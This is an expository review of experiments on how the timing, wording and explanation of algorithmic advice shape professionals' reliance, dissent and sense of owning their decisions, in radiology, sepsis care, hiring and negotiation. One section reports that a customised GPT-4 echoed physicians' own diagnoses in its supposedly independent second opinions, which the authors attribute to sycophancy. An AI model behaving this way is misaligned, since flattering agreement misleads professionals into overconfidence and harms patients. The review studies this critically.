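# How the timing, wording and explanation of algorithmic advice affect professionals' ownership of their decisions

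## What decision ownership means and how studies test it

Doctors, recruiters, forensic assessors and other professionals increasingly make decisions with advice from a computer program. The program may estimate a patient's risk, rank job applicants or score the chance that an offender will commit another crime. The professional then decides, and answers for the result. Decision ownership is the professional's sense that the decision is their own, reflects their reasoning and is theirs to answer for. The way the program presents its advice may affect both this sense of ownership and how closely the professional follows the advice. These are separate effects, and researchers have measured the second far more often.

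Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist's reading of a head CT scan. A program correctly marked the scan abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding in the brain and signed a report saying so. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Each juror received one of two versions of the case. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the program flagged it, nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the program's output, 53% did. These figures measure how jurors assigned blame. They do not show how far the radiologist felt the report was their own, or whether the program's mark influenced the reading.

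### Ownership, reliance and dissent

A study of advice displays can record reliance and dissent as well as ownership. Reliance is how far the final decision follows the advice, whatever the professional says about it. Dissent, also called an override, is a final decision that differs from the advice.

Reliance and dissent can occur together when the decision is a quantity, such as a drug dose, rather than a yes or no. A physician who had 10 milligrams in mind, saw a recommendation of 20 and prescribed 15 has moved toward the advice and still departed from it. Agreement does not prove reliance either, since a radiologist who would have reported a bleed anyway agrees with the program without relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the reliance level as the probability that the final decision matches the program's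 recommendation in cases where the recommendation differs from the person's own judgment. If a radiologist and a program disagree on 20 scans out of 100, and the radiologist ends up with the program's answer on 12 of those 20, the reliance level is 0.6.

A professional can follow advice and still fully own the decision. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of a drug recommendation tool. One physician might well prescribe the drug the tool recommended, but only after working through the patient's other illnesses. The paper's title quotes another, speaking as the prescriber. The physicians were only imagining using the tool, so the interviews are better evidence of how they see their position than of how they would feel after months of routine use. Much of what they described was legal risk ("my license that's on the line"),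 and a person can know they are legally liable for a decision without feeling that it came from their own reasoning.

Overriding the advice, however, can leave a professional feeling exposed, with some reason. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-juror experiment, argues in Penn State's account that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with the program, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises an earlier study of more than 1,300 people, who tended to see a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality that AI had found.

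Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked physicians as well as lay people a similar question. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable a fictional physician's chemotherapy decision had been after it harmed a patient. When an AI program had recommended the standard dose, US lay participants gave an average of 5.45 to a physician who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The 248 German physicians in the study gave averages of 6.03 and 5.31. Rejecting the advice also meant departing from standard care, which might alone explain the gap. But US lay participants and German physicians both rated the same nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the program had recommended it than when the physician had chosen it against the program's advice. German lay participants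 did not rate the two cases differently. No group gave lower ratings to a physician for rejecting nonstandard advice in favour of the usual dose, so rejecting the program's advice did not always make a decision seem less reasonable.

The feeling of exposure may also fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, found that radiologists were at first a little wary of disagreeing with the program but soon became comfortable overriding it. They reasoned that they knew the patient's history and earlier images, which the software did not have.

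### Questionnaire measures of ownership

Researchers can observe reliance and dissent in the decisions themselves. For ownership they have to ask, usually by inviting people to agree or disagree with short statements on a seven-point scale. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, used such statements with 800 lay participants who prepared for a negotiation, and their wording shows what the main terms mean:

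- Psychological ownership is the sense that the resulting work is one's own: "The preparation I produced felt like my own work."
- Felt responsibility is the part of ownership that concerns being answerable for the outcome: "I felt responsible for the content of the preparation I produced."
- Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling what one does: "I had control over how I prepared my negotiation answers."

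Decision ownership, as defined above, covers the first two statements and a third, on whether the work reflected the participant's own reasoning. Ma and colleagues averaged all three into a single ownership score. A person who feels fully answerable for work that someone else in effect wrote will therefore score near the middle of the scale, as will a person who gives middling answers to all three statements.

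Agency is distinct from ownership. Bart, Wenke and Rieger (2023), in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*, define it as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Someone who freely chooses which of a program's paragraphs to keep has plenty of control but may not feel like the author. In the negotiation experiment, ownership fell while agency held steady. The choice of questionnaire also matters, because the scale that Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) developed in *The Sense of Agency Scale* measures a person's general beliefs about being in control, which an advice display is unlikely to change in an afternoon. Statements about the task just finished, such as "I chose how to respond" in a scale reprinted in *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, come closer to measuring agency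 in a single decision.

A questionnaire also cannot replace a record of decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 lay participants rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and intelligence showed no detectable change. Participants did report feeling more influenced, but a study that measured only trust would not have detected the effect.

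### The standard experiment

Most experiments on advice displays follow roughly the same plan. Researchers collect cases with known answers, such as scans with a diagnosis that later tests confirmed, or treatment problems that a panel of specialists scored beforehand. They attach advice to each case and make some of it wrong on purpose, because if the advice were always right, they could not tell participants who judged well from those who merely followed it. They then randomly assign participants to versions of the display that differ in a single feature, and compare the final decisions. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance is evidence that the feature caused it.

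Display features include when the advice appears, whether it is called information, a recommendation or a decision, and how it expresses risk and confidence. They also include the explanation beside the advice, how forcefully the advice interrupts the work, the rule that determines whether it appears at all, notices about responsibility, and the system's record of disagreements.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, ran a version of this experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible choice in advance. The advice came from a real model on hard cases, where it was often wrong, rather than from planted errors. Each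 physician worked through four to six cases and saw advice in all but one, which served as the comparison. Physicians received, at random, one recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid.

A physician who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw it chose an optimal treatment in 56.3%, compared with 47.1% without any advice, but that difference could have been due to chance. Many neither accepted the advice nor ignored it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away in fluid or drug dose, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Counting only acceptances would classify all these choices as disagreement, although the advice had probably influenced them. Advice can affect even professionals who do not follow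 it. One participant reported spending longer on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Once a study contains both right and wrong advice, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | The professional accepts it | The professional rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
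| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Justified dissent |

The table shows why a low rate of dissent is neither good nor bad in itself. A display that makes people more willing to disagree with the advice may reduce overreliance and increase underreliance by the same amount, leaving accuracy unchanged.

Guo and colleagues object to this scheme because it grades people with hindsight. Suppose a program is right in nine out of ten disagreements with a physician, and nothing in the cases reveals which one it got wrong. The physician's best policy is to follow the program every time, yet the table would count one of the ten decisions as overreliance. Guo and colleagues propose comparing a person's reliance level with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They also separate losses caused by following the program too often or too seldom overall from losses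 caused by following it on the wrong cases. The first problem calls for a better idea of how accurate the program is, and the second for more attention to each case or more useful information about it. Most studies nevertheless use the four cells, which require only the correct answer and the final decision.

Much overreliance stems from a tendency usually called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the program raised no flag. The experiments mostly capture commission errors, which are easy to overcount because some participants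 would have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It includes only cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment.

The effect can be large among professionals. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, discussed in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that were presented as a program's, though no real program produced them. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to make the program seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns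 against applying these figures to practice. Experience gave fuller protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. False alarms reduced the inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, but the very experienced readers' total stayed at 19, although 30 readings per group is a small sample.

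Results from lay people require even more caution. Nine of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether an offender would commit another crime. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on something close to their own job. Lack of motivation may well explain much of the lay results, but it can hardly explain the results from the mammography readers, who were doing a familiar task.

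Which decision a study records also matters. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents saw wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. If the study had recorded only the category, the residents would have seemed to decide these cases independently of the AI.

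### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, reliance can take any value between ignoring the advice and adopting it. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a physician puts a patient's risk of a complication at 30%, sees a program's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 20 / 40 = 0.5, because the physician moved halfway to the program's estimate. A value of 0 means the physician kept the first estimate, and 1 means the physician adopted the program's. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical average in this line of research, which would move the same physician from 30% to 42%. The measure has long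 been used, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking in schizophrenia, dropped the 2.33% of answers where this happened. Final estimates that overshoot the advice give values above 1, and researchers commonly set these to 1, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* did.

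Averages hide more than these rare cases do. If one physician stays at 30% and a colleague moves to the advised 70%, their mean weight of advice is 0.5, though neither compromised. Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether changing an estimate improved it. If the patient's true risk was 30%, any move toward 70% made the estimate worse.

The formula also needs a first estimate, which professionals who see the advice from the start never give. In those cases, researchers have to infer reliance by comparing people who saw the advice with people who did not. Asking for a first estimate lets researchers use the formula, but it changes the work because professionals then commit to a judgment before they see the advice.

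## Showing advice before or after the professional's own judgment

A radiologist reading an X-ray with the help of a program can see the program's advice before or after making a judgment. In the advice-first order, the image and the program's marks appear together, and the radiologist studies both before signing a report. In the judgment-first order, the radiologist records a provisional reading from the image alone, then sees the program's marks and keeps or changes the reading.

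When professionals record an answer before seeing the advice and another afterwards, researchers can count how often the advice changed a decision. If the advice comes first, researchers have to infer reliance by comparing groups, because each professional gives only one answer per case.

Some tests of medical software have physicians record their own judgment before they see the software's advice. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care physicians checked chest X-rays for air trapped around the lung. They recorded a reading, immediately saw the AI's heatmap, a coloured overlay on suspicious areas, and then recorded a final reading. Each physician's first reading was the baseline for the second. Part of any improvement in such a test may come from looking twice, and a hospital that shows the heatmap from the start cannot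 assume it will get the same results.

### Anchoring and the cost of revising

The usual worry about showing advice first is anchoring, in which a value or answer seen early influences the judgment that follows. A physician who reads "pneumonia" before examining the patient's results may start from that diagnosis and adjust too little. The physician may also search too narrowly, looking for signs of pneumonia, finding some, and never listing the alternatives they would have considered without the advice.

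Recording a judgment first protects that initial search, but the professional's own answer can then become the anchor. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compare reopening a completed diagnosis to resuming a task after an interruption. The physician has to recall the reasons for the first answer, look at the evidence again and decide a second time. That takes mental effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid such effort across a wide range of tasks. Regret may also make physicians reluctant to change their answer. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people who reverse a decision feel more regret afterwards, even when reversals improve results on average.

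Both mechanisms predict that professionals will follow advice less when they see it after forming their own judgment. Neither predicts better decisions, because professionals would also be less likely to follow correct advice.

### Forced first judgments in lay experiments

Researchers first tested the two orders mostly on lay people. According to Fogliato and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen found that people were marginally more accurate when asked to make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In a later online experiment, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders.

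The best-known of these experiments is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It tested cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that push people to think for themselves before they accept advice. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, with or without a note on its confidence. Others faced one of three forcing functions: they had to record their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

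When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who met an obstacle first. This forcing reduced overreliance but did not remove it. On the same questions, participants without AI identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had AI with forcing and 8% for those who had AI without it. Across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, forcing made no detectable difference to performance.

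These results support asking professionals for their own judgment before showing them advice less strongly than it may seem. The 48% figure combines all three obstacles, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so a half-minute wait may have worked about as well as recording an answer first. The participants also had no professional habits or responsibility for patients.

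### How the order affects agreement among professionals

Fogliato and colleagues ran their experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Eleven worked advice-first and eight judgment-first, and the median experience in both groups was nine years. Each radiologist checked the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. For each finding, they estimated its likelihood, marked it present or absent, and indicated whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave a probability for each finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above. To establish the correct answers, 10 to 13 other radiologists read each image independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them reported it.

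The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the advice-first group and 89% in the judgment-first group. These figures are poor measures of reliance because the AI flagged only 11% of findings. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would also have matched it 89% of the time. The two groups differ more clearly on the flagged findings and on the findings where the other radiologists' verdict was most dependable.

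| | Advice-first | Judgment-first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right (most dependable findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong (most dependable findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Correct answers overall | 91% | 90% |
| Second opinion wanted on a finding the radiologist reported and the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
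| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Recording a provisional judgment lowered agreement with both right and wrong advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, more often than either group. The individual differences are uncertain because the study included so few radiologists. For instance, the gap on flagged findings is statistically significant by the study's own lenient threshold but not by the usual one.

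The strongest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% line. A finding rated at 59% and one rated at 60% are almost equally likely to be present, but only the second gets a red triangle. Advice-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Judgment-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%, a much smaller jump. The triangle itself seems to have influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start. Seeing it first made little difference for findings that need immediate care, where the groups reported 67% and 65% of the flagged items. The radiologists may have examined those findings more carefully.

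The researchers could also count revisions in the judgment-first group, because it had recorded its first answers. The eight radiologists changed 70 of 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers where they had initially disagreed with the AI, which is a reliance level of roughly 0.05 on Guo and colleagues' measure. Most of the changes added a finding that the AI had flagged. There is no equivalent figure for the advice-first group.

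The requests for a second opinion are harder to interpret. Overall, both groups wanted one on about 1% of findings. Judgment-first radiologists wanted fewer than advice-first radiologists when they disagreed with the AI, but slightly more when they and the AI both reported a finding (3% for judgment-first, 1% for advice-first). The gap was widest for critical findings that the radiologist reported and the AI had not flagged, at 22% for advice-first and 9% for judgment-first. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice-first group gave the AI's view more weight. It could equally mean that people who had already committed to an answer felt surer of it. Some radiologists never wanted a second opinion, so a few individuals could also account for much of the difference. The survey covered confidence, workload and usefulness, but not whether the radiologists felt the diagnosis was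 their own.

### How the order affects accuracy

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians diagnosed patient cases while thinking aloud, which let the researchers analyse their reasoning as well as their answers. The physicians received AI advice together with the clinical information, after making an initial diagnosis, or not at all. Diagnoses were most accurate when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and least accurate when there was none. Calibration, the agreement between a physician's confidence and how often the physician is right, followed the same order.

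Physicians who saw the advice after making their own diagnosis had worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, whereas commitment to a first answer would predict that they would gain less. Thinking aloud may have contributed to this, because a physician who has to voice a reason for keeping a diagnosis cannot avoid reconsidering it as easily as one who clicks a button.

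Everett, Bunning and colleagues did not find the same advantage in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They enrolled 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to work on written cases drawn from real patients. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. Twenty-seven physicians pasted each case into the program and read its analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in both the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis, they had to decide whether to revise their answers. The program could also compare the two analyses side by side and criticise each diagnosis. It did this automatically for the physicians who had answered first and on request for the others.

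For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group each answer came from gave the advice-first physicians an average of 85% and the judgment-first physicians 82%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, advice-first physicians scored 8.9% higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary outcome, and Everett and colleagues call the study exploratory.

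The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis averaged 75% on their first answers. After they saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Seeing the advice second did not stop them from using it, though some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the case.

### The physician's influence on the AI

In a judgment-first workflow, the physician's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the AI's supposedly independent second opinions often resembled what the physician had just written. They sampled 29 cases from each order, matched by patient case, and checked how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had first proposed. The advice-first physicians had recorded no first answers, so the researchers compared both samples with the judgment-first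 group's answers. The AI's list included all three diagnoses in 3% of the sample when it had received only the case, and in 48% when it had also received the physician's answers. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

The customised program had explicit instructions to prevent this. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes the instructions, which told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. But the physicians pasted in the case and their answers together, so the model had both before it began to respond. Everett and colleagues link the result to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards answers people like.

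The sample was so small that 3% is one case and 48% is fourteen, and the researchers devised the comparison after seeing the transcripts. The program also offered five diagnoses and the physician only three, so the program could include all of the physician's diagnoses and still add two of its own. Even so, a difference this large affects how much the AI's agreement can reassure a physician.

Suppose the question is whether a patient has a clot in the lung. The physician is right in 75% of such cases and the AI in 85%, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, the shared answer is right about 94% of the time:

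(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 0.94

Suppose that in half the cases the AI repeats the physician's answer. The two will agree more often than if the AI always answered independently, but the shared answer will be right only about 83% of the time. A physician who mistakes this agreement for an independent check will be too confident.

Where the software allows it, a fairly simple remedy is to have the program analyse the case and store its result before the physician submits anything. The image classifiers in the veterinary experiment used the X-rays alone, so the radiologists' readings could not affect the classifiers' estimates.

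*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI each assess a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this scheme with existing data from ten sets of decisions, some by professionals and some by lay people, and compared it with showing people the AI's advice. The scheme was more accurate in all ten sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, but it did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The first professional also loses the final say in disputed cases, since the second person's answer becomes the decision.

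### Why the experiments disagree about judgment-first work

Whether judging before seeing the AI's advice improves accuracy depends on how people resolve disagreements with the AI. In the data Berger and colleagues pooled, people whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. People whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time.

Take the same physician and AI as before, right in 75% and 85% of cases. Out of 100 cases, both are right in about 64, only the physician in 11, only the AI in 21, and neither in 4. At Berger and colleagues' rates, the physician would finish with about 80 correct answers:

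64 + (0.80 × 11) + (0.34 × 21) ≈ 80

That is better than working alone but worse than copying the AI every time. Suppose an advice-first display makes the physician more likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, so that both rates become 60%. Correct answers rise to about 83, even though the physician now accepts wrong advice twice as often. A judgment-first display can do better than that only if it helps the physician tell good advice from bad. If the physician keeps 90% of the right first answers and adopts 60% of the correct advice, the total is about 87.

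This explains much of the pattern. The AI was more accurate than the people in both the veterinary experiment and the Everett trial, so following its advice more often did little harm and may have helped. Yin and colleagues found a benefit because their physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. It is less clear why that happened in their experiment and not in the veterinary one, but there are several possible explanations.

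The tasks were very different. The veterinary radiologists checked one image for 33 items, most of them absent, without a medical history. The physicians in Yin and colleagues' study built a diagnosis from clinical information, so they had a chain of reasoning to review. But the physicians in the Everett trial also diagnosed full cases and did no better when they made their own judgment first, so the difference in tasks cannot fully explain the results.

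The explanation that accompanied the advice probably mattered more. A veterinary radiologist who disagreed with the AI saw a triangle and a percentage but no reasoning. Yin and colleagues' physicians could examine the AI's reasoning, and they did so more actively when they already had a diagnosis to compare it with. The Everett trial is partly consistent with this. Its AI also gave reasons, and the physicians who made their own judgment first readily revised their answers. Fourteen of the 43 wrote nothing to the program beyond the required input, but all fourteen changed something after reading its analysis. However, the AI tended to repeat their diagnoses, so they may have missed the contrary opinions that Yin and colleagues' physicians found most useful.

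Expertise is a less likely explanation, although experienced radiologists might be expected to trust their first reading. Lay people also resisted correct advice in the pooled data, and years of experience made no significant difference to scores in the Everett trial. *Work Design in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) sets out Yin, Ngiam and Teo's original plan to test whether expertise changes the effect of timing. How physicians check their own thinking may matter more than how long they have practised. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians received both correct and incorrect AI advice. Wrong diagnoses often resulted from shortcomings in how they monitored and controlled their own reasoning.

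The remaining factor is the effort of revising. The veterinary radiologists had completed a long form before they saw the AI's estimates, and leaving it unchanged took no work. The Everett trial required physicians to revise or retain their answers, so keeping an answer was also a decision. The radiologists revised their answers in only 5% of disagreements, which suggests that the form discouraged them from reconsidering. Fogliato and colleagues mention the alternative of asking radiologists to review only the findings on which they and the AI disagree.

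The most plausible explanations seem to be that the advice came without reasons and that revising takes effort. The two may work together, since a tired reader who sees only a percentage has little reason to reopen 33 answers. This is conjecture, because none of the three experiments varied either factor separately from the order of work.

### Patients' trust in the two orders

Patients' views on the order differ from those of the radiologists, who found the AI less useful when it came second. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 570 people in Germany to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The physician either looked at the AI's output alongside the images or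 formed an assessment before seeing it.

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, average trust in the medical decision was higher if the physician judged first (5.35 on a seven-point scale) than if the physician saw the suggestion from the start (4.87). Trust averaged 5.17 when the physician worked without AI. When the AI only highlighted features, trust was about 5.5 in either order. Willingness to follow the physician's advice was also higher when the physician judged before seeing the AI's suggested diagnosis, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

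In the comments, people worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician, and several wanted the physician to state a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The physician did something close to this in the judgment-first versions, telling the patient the assessment before turning to the AI. A first judgment that the physician silently enters into a computer might not have the same effect. The participants were also young, 25 on average, and many were employees studying part-time, while two of the four consultations concerned diseases more common in older people.

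Their preference is consistent with the judgments of the mock jurors described earlier, who were less likely to find a breach of care when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's output. A professional may therefore have reasons unrelated to accuracy for recording a first judgment, such as reassuring patients or showing a court that the reading was independent.

### Time pressure

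In the veterinary experiment, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both orders, even though judging first added a step. Reading speeds varied so widely, from about one minute per image to more than six, that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The advice-first group gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 when asked whether the AI had made them faster, compared with 2.5 in the judgment-first group. In the Everett trial, judgment-first cases took 688 seconds on average and advice-first cases 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six judgment-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

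Most clinics can spare a minute and a half on a ten-minute case, but not while a patient is bleeding. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians watched videos of medical emergencies and decided whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Of the 132 correct answers, clinicians gave 88 before the AI's recommendation appeared. Another 29 were first answers given after it appeared, and only 15 were changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, but that these often arrived after they had made an initial decision.

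In an emergency, clinicians may form a first judgment without software requiring it. Withholding advice until they enter that judgment would add a delay and could keep a useful warning from those who have not yet decided. Requiring a judgment first is a poor choice whenever recording it would hold up treatment that has to start within minutes.

Professionals cannot record their own judgment first when they learn of the case from the program's message. A nurse who gets an alert that a patient on another ward is deteriorating has no earlier assessment to record. Similarly, when software moves a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of a radiologist's list, the scan's position already reveals what the program found. The radiologist can still read the scan before opening the program's detailed marks, but that reading is not independent of the program.

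## Whether the order of work changes felt ownership

Professionals who judge a case before seeing the advice might feel more ownership of their decision, even when judging first does not make it more accurate. They have already worked through the case and have their own answer to compare with the advice. The most direct test is a hiring experiment in which most participants were students.

### Seeing a ranking of applicants before or after choosing

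Langer and colleagues (2020), in *Changing the Means of Managerial Work*, asked 122 people in Germany to imagine they were hiring sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to six applicants introduce themselves in one-minute recordings before choosing one applicant. Thirty-six participants saw an automated system's ranking before they opened the recordings. Another 44 chose an applicant first, then saw the same ranking and could change their choice. The remaining 42 never saw a ranking.

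The ranking put two applicants in each of three grades. It was always right, because the researchers had written the applicants' speeches to fit the job well, moderately or badly. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the ranking was.

Langer and colleagues expected people who saw the ranking first to feel less responsible, because research on job design holds that people feel responsible for work when they have autonomy. A recruiter who starts from a ranking may feel that the system has already made the choice, even after listening to every applicant. After the first, third and fifth rounds, participants rated three statements about responsibility, including "I feel responsible for the outcome of this hiring decision." They also rated their satisfaction with each of these decisions and their self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability to do a task. All scores are on seven-point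 scales.

| | No ranking | Ranking first | Own choice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility, round 1 | 5.68 | 5.54 | 5.71 |
| Felt responsibility, round 3 | 5.70 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| Felt responsibility, round 5 | 5.67 | 5.77 | 5.89 |
| Satisfaction with the decision, average of the three rounds | 5.72 | 5.76 | 5.99 |
| Self-efficacy in hiring, before the first round | 4.62 | 4.44 | 4.61 |
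| Self-efficacy in hiring, after the last round | 5.07 | 4.78 | 5.30 |

People who saw the ranking first scored 0.13 standard deviations lower on felt responsibility than the other two groups combined, but the difference was not reliable (95% confidence interval from 0.52 lower to 0.26 higher). People who chose first were 0.46 standard deviations more satisfied than the others, and their self-efficacy also grew more.

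Participants who saw the ranking first were about as satisfied with their decisions as those who had no ranking, so the satisfaction result does not show that seeing it first made people unhappy with their decisions. Langer and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that seeing the ranking first would lower satisfaction. They later changed the prediction to higher satisfaction among people who chose first.

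Participants may have liked the ranking simply because it usually matched their own choices. It matched 84% of their first choices and differed from only about 35 of 220. Langer and colleagues suggest that participants took the ranking as feedback on how well they were doing, which would also explain the growth in self-efficacy. With a less reliable system or a harder task, the ranking would differ from more first choices, which might leave people confused and less satisfied. Working recruiters might also react differently, since they know more about the consequences of a bad hire and have less time to listen to every applicant.

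### Ownership of an analysis that AI helped to write

A recruiter can feel fully responsible for a hire and still feel that the ranking determined the choice. The ownership score in Ma and colleagues' negotiation experiment covers both feelings.

The 800 lay participants represented a fictitious aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. They had 15 minutes to read 15 documents, totalling nearly 7,000 words, and prepare for talks with the militia member who controlled access to the camp. They then answered written questions using any notes and AI output they had kept.

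One group of participants had only the documents and a notepad, and a second group also had a chatbot. A third group had the chatbot and a preparation sheet that the AI had filled in beforehand with what each side wanted, where they agreed and clashed, and what deals might work. For the fourth group, the same sheet started empty and was filled in as they talked to the chatbot. Participants could accept or reject later changes to it.

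| | No AI | Chatbot | Completed analysis | Analysis built step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership (out of 7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |
| Sense of agency (out of 7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Used the chatbot at least once | – | 82% | 63% | 91% |
| Finished the study | 48.3% | 54.6% | 45.1% | 44.9% |

Ownership was lower with AI than without it (g = −0.42, a difference in averages of 0.42 standard deviations), and lower still with a preparation sheet than with the chatbot alone (g = −0.23). Ownership did not differ detectably between the completed and step-by-step versions of the sheet (g = −0.08). Agency was nearly the same in all four groups.

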